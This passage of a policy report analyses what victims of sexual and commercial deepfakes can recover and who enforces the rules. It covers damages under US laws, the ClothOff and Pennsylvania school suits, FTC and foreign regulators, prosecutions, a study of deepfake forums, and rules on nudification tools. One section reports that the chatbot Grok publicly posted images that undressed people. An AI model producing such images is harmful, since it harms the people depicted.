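| NO FAKES bill, against an individual | $5,000 per work | Actual losses plus profits if higher; punitive damages as well | A winning claimant, or a winning defendant if the claim was in bad faith |
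| NO FAKES bill, against most companies | $25,000 per work | Same | Same |
| NO FAKES bill, against a platform that made no good faith effort to comply | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | Same | Same |

The lowest figure, $750, comes from section 3344 of the California Civil Code, which covers advertising and merchandise. A dead celebrity's heirs have the same minimum for those uses, but *California AB 1836* (2024) gives them at least $10,000 if someone puts a replica of the celebrity in a film or recording. Unlike living people who sue over their own likeness, heirs must register their claim with the state, and they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

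Victims of sexual deepfakes can recover more. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) lets them receive up to $50,000 without proving a loss, up from $30,000, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, up from $150,000. Malice includes an intent to harm the victim, so a man who posts a fake nude of his former girlfriend to humiliate her could owe up to $250,000. If the defendant acted without malice, a court could still award only $1,500.

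Under the federal measures too, a student in a sexual fake may on paper be entitled to far more than an actor in a fake advertisement. The DEFIANCE Act's basic award of $150,000 is thirty times what an individual would owe for one replica under the NO FAKES bill. The larger award of $250,000 might become normal in school cases, because the act's text requires only that the conduct relate to harassment of the victim, and circulating a fake nude of a classmate could easily qualify.

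Whether a law sets damages per image or per lawsuit can matter as much as the amount. Under the U.S. Senate's NO FAKES bill, a man who posted twenty fake pictures of a woman could owe her $100,000, because the bill sets damages per work and each picture is a separate work. The 2022 law does not specify whether its $150,000 applies to each image, as the parents in Westfield assumed, or to the whole lawsuit.

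Defendants would pay the NO FAKES sums to the injured person, although CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) describes them as fines. A platform that had made no good faith effort to comply would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 copies or showings. If a court counted every view as a showing, 150 views of a fake of a student would bring the same statutory damages as 47 million views of a fake of a singer, and eight views, the average in the experiment on X, would bring $40,000.

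### What a licence fee adds

Claimants who can prove larger losses can recover those instead, which can reverse the order in the table for people who sell their likeness. The retailer GNC kept using the model Jason Olive in its advertising after its right to do so expired. A California jury put his actual damages at $213,000, or 284 times the statutory minimum.

The same jury awarded Olive another $910,000 for emotional distress. A private individual can be just as distressed, and section 3344 allows such awards even to people whose likeness has no commercial value. But she would have to pay lawyers without knowing whether a jury would take her distress seriously, while Olive could expect substantial compensation for the unpaid use alone.

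The right to claim an advertiser's profits also favours people whose faces sell products. Under section 3344, the claimant need only prove the revenue that came from the use, and the advertiser must then prove its expenses, so she does not have to reconstruct the company's accounts. But she can claim only the profit that her likeness produced. If a clone of a famous singer performs a jingle and sales double, much of the increase may be due to the singer. If the advertiser uses an unknown woman's face, it can argue that any pleasant face would have sold as much.

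A classmate who shares a fake nude for free makes no profit, but a defendant who runs a subscription site or sells fakes to order may. California lets the victim recover that profit on top of statutory damages. The DEFIANCE Act would make her choose between the two, because the bill counts the defendant's profits as part of actual damages, which she can claim only instead of the fixed $150,000. She would have to give up that sum to pursue profits that she might struggle to trace.

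An actress in a sexual fake can use these options too. If the fake cost her a $1 million contract, she could claim that loss under the 2022 law or the DEFIANCE Act instead of the fixed sum, provided she could prove the fake caused it. The student has the same choice, but a summer job she didn't get would have paid far less than $150,000. Fixed sums therefore only narrow the gap between what the two women can recover.

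### Who pays the lawyers

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. All the statutes in the table change that rule, but in different ways. Section 3344 makes the loser pay the winner's fees, even when the loser is the person who sued over their likeness. Kierin Kirby, the singer of the band Deee-Lite, sued the distributors of a video game, claiming they had used her likeness for one of its characters. In *Kirby v. Sega*, the California courts held that the First Amendment protected the game, and she had to pay the distributors' legal fees.

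In a hypothetical small claim under such a rule, a woman finds her photograph in a local advertisement and sues for $750. She has an 80% chance of winning, and each side spends $30,000 on lawyers.

| Who pays the fees | Her average result | Her worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | −$29,400 | −$30,000 |
| The loser pays both | −$11,400 | −$60,000 |
| The advertiser pays hers if she wins, and she never pays its fees | −$5,400 | −$30,000 |

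California's rule improves her average result considerably compared with the usual American rule, but it doubles what she can lose. An actor with the same odds may accept that risk, but someone with $20,000 in savings probably won't, even if her lawyer says the claim is strong.

The laws on sexual images avoid this problem because they let only the victim recover fees. The NO FAKES bill would do nearly the same. A court would have to award reasonable fees to a winning claimant, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the claimant had not sued in good faith. A teacher who sued because she honestly but wrongly believed a recording was a fake of her would have to pay her own lawyer, but not the defendant's.

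Fee recovery can also help a claimant who never reaches trial. The advertiser in the invented case risks $60,750 if it fights and loses, so it would be sensible to offer the claimant a few thousand dollars at the start, which she might gladly accept. But the threat of a fee award has little effect on a defendant who has no money, and she couldn't collect her fees from him any more than the rest of the judgment.

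### Finding the person to sue

A person in a fake advertisement can usually start with the company whose product it promotes. The victim of an anonymous account has to spend money before she knows whether there is anyone worth suing. She typically files a lawsuit against an unnamed "John Doe" and asks a judge for early permission to demand records from the platform. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address. She then needs another court order to make the internet provider reveal whose connection it was.

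Judges do not always grant early access to evidence. In *Karcz v. El Mezouak* (2026), a claimant without a lawyer asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey for it in a dispute over an online media brand. The judge refused but left the claimant free to ask again. The case did not involve a fake, but someone suing over one would have to make the same kind of request.

The NO FAKES bill would let a claimant identify an account holder more cheaply, through a court clerk's subpoena to the platform. She would not have to persuade a judge that she deserved early access to that information. A student could perhaps complete the papers with a good template, whereas a John Doe lawsuit normally requires a lawyer. Famous claimants would also save money on tracing, but the savings would matter more to people who could not otherwise afford to begin.

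The subpoena might still not get her a name. It would apply to an "online service", and a company that merely provides internet access would count as one only if it had registered an agent to receive notices. Such companies would have little reason to register, because the bill already protects them from liability. If the platform supplied only an IP address, the student might have to sue after all to learn who was using it.

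Making people easier to identify also harms free speech. The clerk would check the papers but not whether the material was satire, so a mayor could use the procedure to find out who had posted a joke about him. The bill's penalty for false notices should discourage some abuse, but the person who posted the joke would not regain his anonymity if a court later ruled for him.

A victim's time to sue can run out while she is still trying to identify whoever made the fake. Under both the NO FAKES bill and California's law on sexual deepfakes, she would have three years from the date she discovered the violation or should have discovered it. The period does not restart when she learns who made the fake. The DEFIANCE Act's ten-year limit is much safer for someone who finds the fake quickly but takes a long time to identify its maker.

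### The case against ClothOff

A New Jersey student has sued both the users of a nudification tool and the people behind it. In 2023 classmates used the app ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. They shared such pictures of her and other girls on Snapchat, according to New Jersey 101.5. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that at first she only wanted to find out what had happened and which images the boys had used.

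She could not easily get those answers through her first lawsuit. It included claims under federal child pornography law, and people facing such claims can refuse to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects them from having to incriminate themselves. Vogt said this made it extremely difficult to get information from anybody. Jurors in a civil case may hold a defendant's silence against him, but bringing the most serious claims can still make it harder for a victim to find out how many pictures exist and who has copies.

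In October 2025 she sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., the company that allegedly runs ClothOff, and two people named as ClothOff's developers. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the developers apparently live in Minsk, Belarus. ClothOff denies that its service can make sexual images of children and says it blocks attempts to produce images of people who have not consented. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* reports that even finding the defendants "has been a challenge".

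A claimant who knows the defendant's name must still deliver the court papers to him, a step lawyers call service. If he is abroad and his address is uncertain, she can ask to serve him by email or through a website. Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant* describes the test that federal judges in New Jersey apply. The test requires that no treaty forbids the method, that the method is reasonably likely to reach the defendant, and that the claimant has genuinely tried ordinary service. In the patent case the paper discusses, the judge refused an earlier request because it lacked enough facts, then approved a later one.

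Courts also refuse alternative service in disputes that look more like a private victim's. In *Yao v. Altatis*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a doctor suing over online posts asked to serve two defendants by email or through their social media accounts. The judge turned him down, though he could try again. But in *Karcz*, the claimant without a lawyer got permission to use an alternative form of service. A patient claimant can often overcome this obstacle, but doing so takes more legal work before anyone has argued about the fake itself.

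The ClothOff lawsuit mainly seeks to shut down the service and delete its images. A court might order this even if the defendants never appeared, but an American judgment is not automatically enforceable in Minsk. The judgment would have the most effect if companies in the United States were helping to keep the site online. The two main app stores have already removed ClothOff, but it has continued to operate on the web and through a Telegram bot.

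Few private individuals could pay for two lawsuits like these. The student has help from a free legal clinic at Yale Law School and from Vogt, an experienced trial lawyer who represented the wrestler Hulk Hogan against the website Gawker. Many celebrities would be pleased with that representation, but the student's lawyers have still had to spend much of their effort finding someone to answer the claim.

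### Two years to a judgment

Private individuals do win under the 2022 law when they know whom to sue. The plaintiff in *Aaron v. Ferrell*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, had sent a private video of herself to a romantic partner. She said another woman had taken it from his phone and shared it in a Facebook group chat. The video was real. The plaintiff claimed no actual losses, so her claim for money depended entirely on the statutory $150,000.

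She filed the case in June 2023 and won it in July 2025, after an exchange of evidence and a trial before a judge. The defendant denied sharing the video, and the friend who had seen it in the chat had kept no screenshots, so the judge had to decide which witnesses to believe. A screenshot showing the sender and the date, one of the few things in a lawsuit that cost the victim nothing, might have made the dispute much shorter.

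The defendant also argued that the claimant had posted other sexual material online. The judge held that this did not give anyone permission to share a video she had sent privately. This matters to ordinary victims, many of whom have posted a revealing picture at some time. But the judge's opinion is online, and it names her and discusses those posts and the history of her relationship. A claimant who sues to regain control over how others see her may have to let strangers read about her private life.

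Suing under a pseudonym can prevent much of this. The judge in *Aaron* cited an earlier North Carolina case in which someone suing as "Doe" established that a video on Facebook broke the same law. But a pseudonym does not hide the claimant from the defendant or his lawyer, and neighbours and classmates may recognise her from the facts of the case.

### Judgments that nobody can collect

A victim who wins a large judgment may collect little of it. In the largest award for sharing intimate images, a jury in Houston, Texas, ordered a man in August 2023 to pay his former girlfriend $1.2 billion for posting intimate pictures of her, which were real, not synthetic. The jury awarded $200 million for mental anguish and $1 billion as punishment. The man did not appear at the trial, and her lawyer said she was unlikely to recover the money.

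She may still have wanted the verdict. It was a public finding that she had done nothing wrong, and an award that size may frighten other men when $10,000 would not. But it could not pay for her lawyers or for a search of the internet for copies. In a school case, the defendant may be fifteen and have no income, and his parents are not automatically responsible for everything he does. A judgment against him can remain enforceable for years, so he might have to pay something once he starts work, but the victim will have had to pay her own bills long before then.

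Lawyers therefore look for a defendant who has money. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania in June 2026. They allege that the school did nothing while boys generated hundreds of sexual images of at least 59 girls. A school is easy to find and has assets and probably insurance. But the families must show that the school itself was at fault, which is harder than showing that the boys made the images.

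The same families are suing several AI companies they cannot yet name. In Arizona, three women are suing men and companies over pornographic videos that the women say were made from their Instagram posts, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026). Companies that sell such videos may have profits that victims can claim, unlike a boy who shares a picture for free.

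Victims who sue as a group can also divide the cost. If twelve families shared a $120,000 lawsuit, each would pay $10,000, compared with $30,000 for a simpler case brought alone. School fakes often have several victims, so this option is open to some private individuals, but not to a woman whose colleague has made a fake of her alone.

### When a claim is worth bringing

The following calculation combines these costs. It is illustrative, and none of its figures comes from a real case. The claimant first pays to trace the person responsible. If she finds him, she pays for a lawsuit, which she may or may not win, and she recovers only what he can actually pay:

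Net value = P(identify) × [P(win) × collectable award − litigation cost] − tracing cost

| | Student, abuser with little money | Student, abuser with money | Actor, known advertiser | Actor, abuser with little money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of identifying the defendant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Collectable award | $10,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
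| Litigation cost | $30,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Tracing cost | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net value | −$11,600 | +$22,000 | +$232,500 | −$11,600 |

If the abuser has only $10,000, the student can expect to recover $8,000 from a lawsuit that costs $30,000, a loss of $22,000. She has a 30% chance of getting as far as a lawsuit, so her average loss from suing is $6,600, on top of the $5,000 she spends on tracing either way. If he could pay $150,000, the lawsuit would be worth bringing, even though the law and her injury would be the same.

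The student would break even if she could collect about $58,000. California's limit of $50,000 for a sexual deepfake without malice is slightly less than that, not counting any fees she recovers. The federal sums are large enough, but raising them would not help a student whose abuser has $10,000. If she gave up as soon as she discovered how little he had, she would lose $5,000 instead of $11,600.

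Hiring a lawyer who works for a share of the award does not solve this problem. Suppose the abuser has $150,000, and the lawyer takes a third of what the victim recovers but pays all the costs himself. On average, he would earn $12,000 from the case and spend $14,000, so he would probably decline it. He might take it if the court would also order the defendant to pay fees and the defendant could afford them.

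The clerk's subpoena in the NO FAKES bill would make it easier for the student to identify her abuser. If it reduced her tracing cost to $500 and raised her chance of finding him to 50%, her claim against a man with $150,000 would be worth $44,500, about twice as much as before. If he had only $10,000, a lawsuit would still lose her $11,500 on average, because she would be more likely to find a man who could not pay. But she could stop after spending the $500 and have an even chance of knowing who he was, which may be what she wanted most.

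The actor's claim against the advertiser is worth far more than either of the student's claims, even though his lawyers cost five times as much, mostly because he can recover a licence fee and the advertiser can pay it. These advantages don't help him against the anonymous abuser, who has only $10,000 even if a court values the actor's injury at $500,000. He would lose an average of $11,600 by suing the abuser, the same as the student.

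The actor can afford the loss. If he earns $2 million a year, $11,600 is about 0.6% of his income, and he may think it a fair price for discouraging the next person. For a teacher who earns $60,000, it is nearly a fifth of a year's pay. The advantage comes from wealth, which often but not always accompanies fame. A town councillor known by sight throughout the district would have to pay from much the same salary as the teacher.

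## Regulators, prosecutors and free removal services

A teacher who cannot afford a lawsuit needs somebody else to pay for enforcement. A regulator can pressure the platform, a prosecutor can charge the person who made the fake, and a removal service can try to get copies taken down. Their help is free to her, but they decide whether to act.

### The FTC's first six months

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the 48-hour removal rule on 19 May 2026. That day, the FTC (2026) announced a website where people can report a platform that has ignored a valid removal request or offers no way to make one. A relative or a charity can file the report if the victim agrees. But the FTC will not get the picture removed. On its advice page, the agency tells victims that only platforms can do that, and that reports help it hold platforms to account.

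The week before, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. According to The Record, he told them to let people report a picture directly from the post and to give every request an identifying number. The number would help a student without a lawyer prove when her 48 hours began.

On 20 May the FTC wrote to 12 nudification sites, giving each 48 hours to explain how it would comply and warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Staff believed the sites came under the Act and had no removal process, though the letter was not a formal finding. The Act applies to sites that mainly host users' material or regularly publish intimate images without consent. The operator of a tool that sends each picture only to the user who ordered it could argue that the tool does neither. A removal form on ClothOff would also have done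 little to help the New Jersey student, whose classmates shared the pictures on Snapchat.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not seem to have brought a case under the removal rule. In late September it was still explaining to the public how to file reports, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Six months is a short time to investigate and sue a company, and the large platforms may be complying. Nobody outside the agency can tell, because it has not published how many reports it has received or what it did with them.

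The FTC's closest case is against Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered to help victims of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. The FTC (2026) sued the company in October. It allegedly charged thousands of dollars and did not provide the promised services, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). A federal court has halted the company's activities while the case continues. A frightened teenager is more likely than a film star to choose such a service from an advertisement, because a film star has a lawyer or an agent who can recommend somebody competent.

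Victims might receive no money even if a case under the Act succeeds. Civil penalties generally go to the U.S. Treasury, as David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained in Marketplace's *Where does money collected from corporate fines go* (2022). Facebook's $5 billion penalty over its users' data went to the Treasury. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe up to $5.3 million, none of which would go to the people who made them. The FTC can probably also ask a court for damages on victims' behalf, because Congress made a breach of the removal rule equivalent to breaking one of the agency's consumer protection rules, but victims cannot force it to do so.

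The FTC also chooses which platforms to pursue, and it has a little over $400 million a year for all its work. Miers worries that this choice lets a government enforce the law selectively. For private individuals, the more likely problem is that one ignored request is too small for a national agency to pursue. Individuals do better when a business has harmed many of them. In 2018 the FTC and the state of Nevada sued MyEx.com, a site that published real intimate pictures of ordinary people and charged some of them for removal. A court shut it down and ordered its operators to pay more than $2 million. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that states struggle to make platforms based elsewhere remove content, while the FTC has a wider reach.

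### Services that ask for removal on a victim's behalf

Other countries have bodies that take up individual cases. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a person, a platform or a hosting company to remove a real or synthetic intimate image within 24 hours. South Korea's state support centre for victims of digital sex crimes searches for copies and asks sites to delete them. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which the charity SWGfL runs, does similar work for adults but has no legal powers.

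| | eSafety, Australia | Support centre, South Korea | Revenge Porn Helpline, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a site | Can order removal | Can request removal; the media regulator can have sites blocked | Can only ask |
| Caseload | About 9,000 reports in 2022–23 | 10,305 people in 2024 | About 22,000 reports in 2024 |
| Reported success | About 98% when it seeks removal | Roughly 70% of requests, 2018 to mid-2024 | About 90% of images reported |
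| Funding | A$42.5 million a year for all the agency's work | A few billion won a year (a few million dollars) | A small service that relies on government grants |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the three countries because they measure different things. The Korean figure is a share of requests, and a single video can produce hundreds of them, many to foreign sites that ignore Korean law. The British figure is a share of images. The Australian figure covers only cases in which eSafety decided to seek removal, and most of its reports that year concerned sextortion, where the picture may never have gone online. All three figures come mainly from cases about real images.

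Still, these services compare well with what victims manage alone. In the 2024 experiment on X, reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals. Like a film star's agency, the services have contacts at the large platforms and staff who know which form to use. They also spare victims from searching for pictures of themselves every week.

South Korea has the best evidence on synthetic images. The number of people who asked its centre for help with them rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024, and more than nine in ten were in their teens or twenties. The centre mostly serves students, for whom suing would seldom be worthwhile.

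Australia's best-known court case, however, concerned prominent women. Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of them on MrDeepFakes. When eSafety ordered him to remove the pictures, he replied that the order meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The regulator sued in October 2023, after he had returned to the country. That December a court fined him A$25,000 for contempt, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a A$343,500 penalty. The money is owed to the state, and the women's names remain secret. The women did not pay for the case, but it took almost two years even though the authorities could identify and arrest Rotondo.

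The helpline also runs StopNCII, a free tool for people anywhere in the world. The FTC explains to American victims that the user selects a picture on her phone or computer, and the tool turns it into a digital fingerprint. Participating platforms receive the fingerprint but never the picture, and block uploads that match. An American charity, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, has a similar service for pictures of minors, called Take It Down like the federal act. These tools give a student something like the protection that Meta's bank of banned images gives a celebrity when a fake of her has made the news. But the student must have a copy of the fake, and the fingerprint does not block uploads to sites that have not joined.

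Ofcom, the British communications regulator, works more like the FTC. Under the Online Safety Act it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it does not rule on individual complaints. In November 2025 it fined the company behind a nudification site £50,000 because the site did not check users' ages. That rule keeps children from seeing pornography but does not protect the women whose photographs users upload, so the site could have complied and continued to make fake nude images of adults.

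Regulators find it harder to enforce the law against foreign sites. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring a request for information, but 4chan had already gone to an American court to argue that Ofcom has no authority over it. The private individuals whose photographs appear on 4chan's request boards depend on the outcome of that case much more than celebrities do.

### Official action over Grok

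Governments acted within days when Grok began publicly posting images that digitally undressed people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot around 10 January 2026. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and then demanded that xAI, which makes Grok, stop producing the images. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris office in early February.

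The clearest result was that X restricted Grok, though the Delft researchers still found sexualised edits after X announced the restrictions. The two Asian governments lifted their blocks after receiving assurances. Fines take much longer. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine, €120 million for faults unrelated to Grok.

Techdirt reports that police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases because X had reported them. By July 2026, xAI was also suing a user.

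Governments moved quickly even though most of the people in these pictures were not celebrities. The scale and visibility of the abuse seem to have mattered more than who was in the pictures. A woman in one of them benefited from the new restrictions without doing anything, but she could not make any of these regulators pursue her own picture. A fake of her from a little-known app would also have caused no international scandal.

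### Whom prosecutors choose

The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, targeted ordinary people. He harassed at least six women, including former partners, from December 2024 to June 2025. He sent one victim's co-workers AI-generated videos of her having sex with her father, according to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years, so most of his sentence must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children.

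His early victims waited months for effective help. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 after one woman reported him. He was released and carried on. Police brought more misdemeanour charges in April, and he posted bail. In June, after more women had come forward, police passed the case to the FBI, which arrested him. The Act had become law the month before, and Ohio had no deepfake law of its own.

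Later cases involve more famous people. The table sets out the main federal actions for which the government has described the victims.

| Action | People depicted | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strahler, sentenced September 2026 | Former partners, other women, local boys | More than 700 images posted |
| Cornelius Shannon, arrested May 2026 | About 90 women | At least 360 albums, viewed millions of times |
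| Arturo Hernandez, arrested May 2026 | About 50 women, some of them not public figures | About 113 albums, viewed nearly a million times |
| CFake.com and SOCFake.com, seized June 2026 | Female celebrities, politicians, royalty, journalists | Hundreds of thousands of images and videos |

Shannon and Hernandez are presumed innocent. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* says that their alleged victims included actresses, singers and politicians, and that Hernandez also posted hundreds of depictions of people who were not public figures.

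The June seizure was the first of a web domain under the Act, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. French police arrested a suspected administrator. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that investigators had interviewed one victim, in February. That interview helped close a site that showed some 14,000 people, so the others did not need to complain.

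Four months later the FBI and French police seized two more sites, which carried child abuse material and intimate images published without consent, according to the Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). Johnson (2026) adds in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* that some of the material seemed to be video of girls, recorded or stolen through social media. International operations are therefore not limited to cases involving celebrities.

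These cases all involve many victims. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that Court Watch, a publication that follows court filings, counted three successful prosecutions by July. Each abuser had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against a man who makes a fake of one former girlfriend.

That doubt seems justified. If 90 schoolboys each publish one fake of a different classmate, they harm as many people as one man who publishes fakes of 90 actresses, but they require 90 investigations. A federal prosecutor with time for one case will sensibly choose the man's. People who make fakes in bulk mostly use famous faces because strangers want those pictures, so the system can favour famous victims even if no prosecutor cares about fame.

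Few reports of intimate image abuse in Britain lead to a charge. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, obtained data from 24 police forces covering January 2019 to July 2022. The forces recorded 13,860 intimate image offences, and about 4% led to a charge or summons. Nearly all of these offences would have involved real images, and the law then required proof that the offender intended to cause distress. The offence has been easier to prove since January 2024, so the rate may have risen. But fakes can be harder to investigate, because a real picture often points to the partner who took it.

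South Korean police have caught far more people. A special operation against sexual deepfakes identified 963 suspects between late August 2024 and the end of March 2025. Of these, 669 were teenagers or younger, including 72 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. These are arrests, not convictions, but they show that police can solve many school cases when a government tells them to.

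Before that campaign, some Korean victims had to investigate their own cases. Women from Seoul National University found that someone was circulating sexual fakes of them on Telegram. Several police stations dropped the women's complaints because officers could not identify a suspect. The women compared notes to narrow down the suspects, and a journalist spent about two years gaining the main offender's trust online before police caught him. In 2024 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, which an appeal court cut to nine. The dozens of victims were well educated and able to cooperate, and a single teenager at an ordinary school would have struggled to do the same.

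Famous people in South Korea have had easier access to the police. In February 2025 HYBE, the company that manages the band BTS, signed an agreement with a provincial police force to work together against deepfakes of its singers. In April the force announced eight arrests. No school has a similar agreement. The HYBE case is the best evidence that fame, or at least a large employer, can speed up a case.

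It is not proof of a general pattern. Testing for one would require the dates of the first complaint and first charge in many cases, sorted by how well known the victims were. No country appears to publish such data. The few American dates do not fit the expected pattern. The FBI arrested Strahler about six months after his harassment began, while Shannon and Hernandez allegedly posted fakes for a year before their arrests. But Strahler was threatening to rape women whose addresses he knew, which police would treat as more urgent than pictures on a website.

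### Sexual fakes after the ban

Prosecutions and penalties could protect even people who never report anything, by deterring people from making fakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tests whether the American ban had that effect at first. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, of Princeton University, studied two events. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, after the president had said he would sign it, and MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May after a service provider dropped it.

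The researchers collected posts from three sites between November 2024 and September 2025. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes of adults who meet its standards for fame. On Website B, users tag their uploads with labels such as "AI-generated" and "Celebrities". The third is a 4chan board for requesting adult material. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts on that board and found that 86.1% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as wives, co-workers or classmates.

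A whole site may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons, so simply comparing activity before and after would have been misleading. Cuevas and Ribeiro therefore built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section. They combined the site's other pornographic sections, which the ban should have affected much less, and weighted them to match the deepfake section's activity before 28 April as closely as possible. They then used this combination to predict what the deepfake section's activity would have been without the two events.

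To judge whether a gap between prediction and reality was unusual, they repeated the analysis on the other sections as if the ban had applied to them. The last column of the table ranks each section by how much worse its prediction became after the events. First place means that the section's prediction worsened more than that of any comparison section.

| Section | Average weekly difference from the prediction | Rank |
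|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

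The researchers found no sustained fall in activity that they could distinguish from chance. In five of the seven comparisons, activity rose clearly above the prediction and stayed there. They conclude that the two events moved the activity to other sites without reducing it. They also found no sign that the sites were taking material down.

The evidence that activity did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it rose. The researchers write that the two events caused the increases on 4chan and Website B, but better image generators could have had the same effect. Ordinary pornography sections gained little from those tools, so the prediction would not have accounted for them. On Website A, activity began to climb in March, before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to a British compliance deadline that month. 4chan was offline for most of the second half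 of April. With only ten sections to compare, it could also have ranked first by chance one time in ten.

On this evidence, the ban did not at first deter fakes of either celebrities or private individuals. Requests for fakes of wives and classmates rose on 4chan. Website A accepts only fakes of people with some public recognition, and its fakes section grew strongly. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell on Website B, but the fall could have been due to chance, and users may have stopped applying a tag that had become risky.

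The data end in September 2025, when nobody had yet been convicted under the Act and platforms had another eight months before they had to meet the 48-hour deadline. The study therefore tests the effects of announcing a criminal ban and losing one large site. It cannot show whether the removal system works.

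## Duties on the makers of AI tools

A ban on publishing fakes applies only after somebody has made one. A rule against the tool can prevent the fake from being made, so nobody has to find, trace or report it. Suppose people use an app to make fake nudes of 10,000 women a month, and one woman in ten ever finds out. Faster removal and larger damages awards can help at most 1,000 of them. If closing the app prevents 40% of the fakes and the rest are made with another app, it protects 4,000 women a month, most of whom would never have known they were at risk.

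### One named singer, or anyone in a photograph

The NO FAKES bill includes a rule about tools. Under the U.S. Senate's text, someone who makes a product or service available to the public could be liable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its main design purpose is to produce unauthorised digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- it has little commercially significant use apart from producing them;
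- the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it as a way to produce them.

A voice model that a website sells under a famous singer's name, without her permission, clearly qualifies, because it imitates one person and the listing names her. The seller could hardly deny knowing what he is offering, and calling the voice "unofficial" would be no defence. Someone who isn't famous would have the same claim if, for example, a colleague trained an image model on photographs of her and shared it on a forum, though most shared models are of celebrities.

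An app that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph is a harder case. Its developers designed and advertised it with no particular woman in mind, so on a narrow reading it is not a tool for making replicas of "specifically identified" people. Other parts of the bill support this reading. The bill defines a digital replica as readily identifiable as some individual, so "specifically identified" would add little if it meant only that the output shows a real person. The bill also gives people a right to authorise the use of their likeness in connection with these products. That right makes sense for the singer's voice model, but the app's developers could not know in advance whom to ask.

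The wider reading relies on the fact that the bill does not specify who must identify the person, or when. A boy who uploads a classmate's photograph identifies her specifically, and the app exists to make replicas of whomever its users choose. The disputed words would still have an effect under this reading, because they would exclude a generator that produces a real person's face by accident. An app with no other serious use also fits the second condition well. The narrow reading seems slightly more natural, but a judge could adopt the wider one without stretching the text much.

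The choice of reading matters because the bill exempts suppliers of products outside the clause from liability for replicas that users publish with them. This exemption suits photo editors and general image generators, but on the narrow reading it would also cover an undressing app. The student could then sue the boy who posted the picture, but would need another law to sue the app's supplier.

The fixed damages are also oddly arranged. A company that makes a covered tool would owe at least $25,000 per product, and an individual $5,000. A registered app store that made no good faith effort to comply could owe $750,000 for the same product, thirty times the company's minimum. The difference arises because a site or app that mainly distributes covered tools does not count as an "online service", so it loses the bill's protections for platforms but also avoids the highest fixed sum.

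### Bans on nudification tools

Newer laws in Europe and the United States target nudification tools whoever the user chooses to undress.

| Law | In force | General-purpose tools | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | 2 December 2026 | Covered if such images are foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| England and Wales | 29 June 2026 | Covered if a reasonable person would think the supplier offers them for this use | Three years in prison |
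| Minnesota | 1 August 2026 | Apparently covered if they enable nude fakes of real people | Fines |
| NO FAKES bill | Not passed | Mostly shielded | $25,000 per product from a company, or losses and profits if higher |

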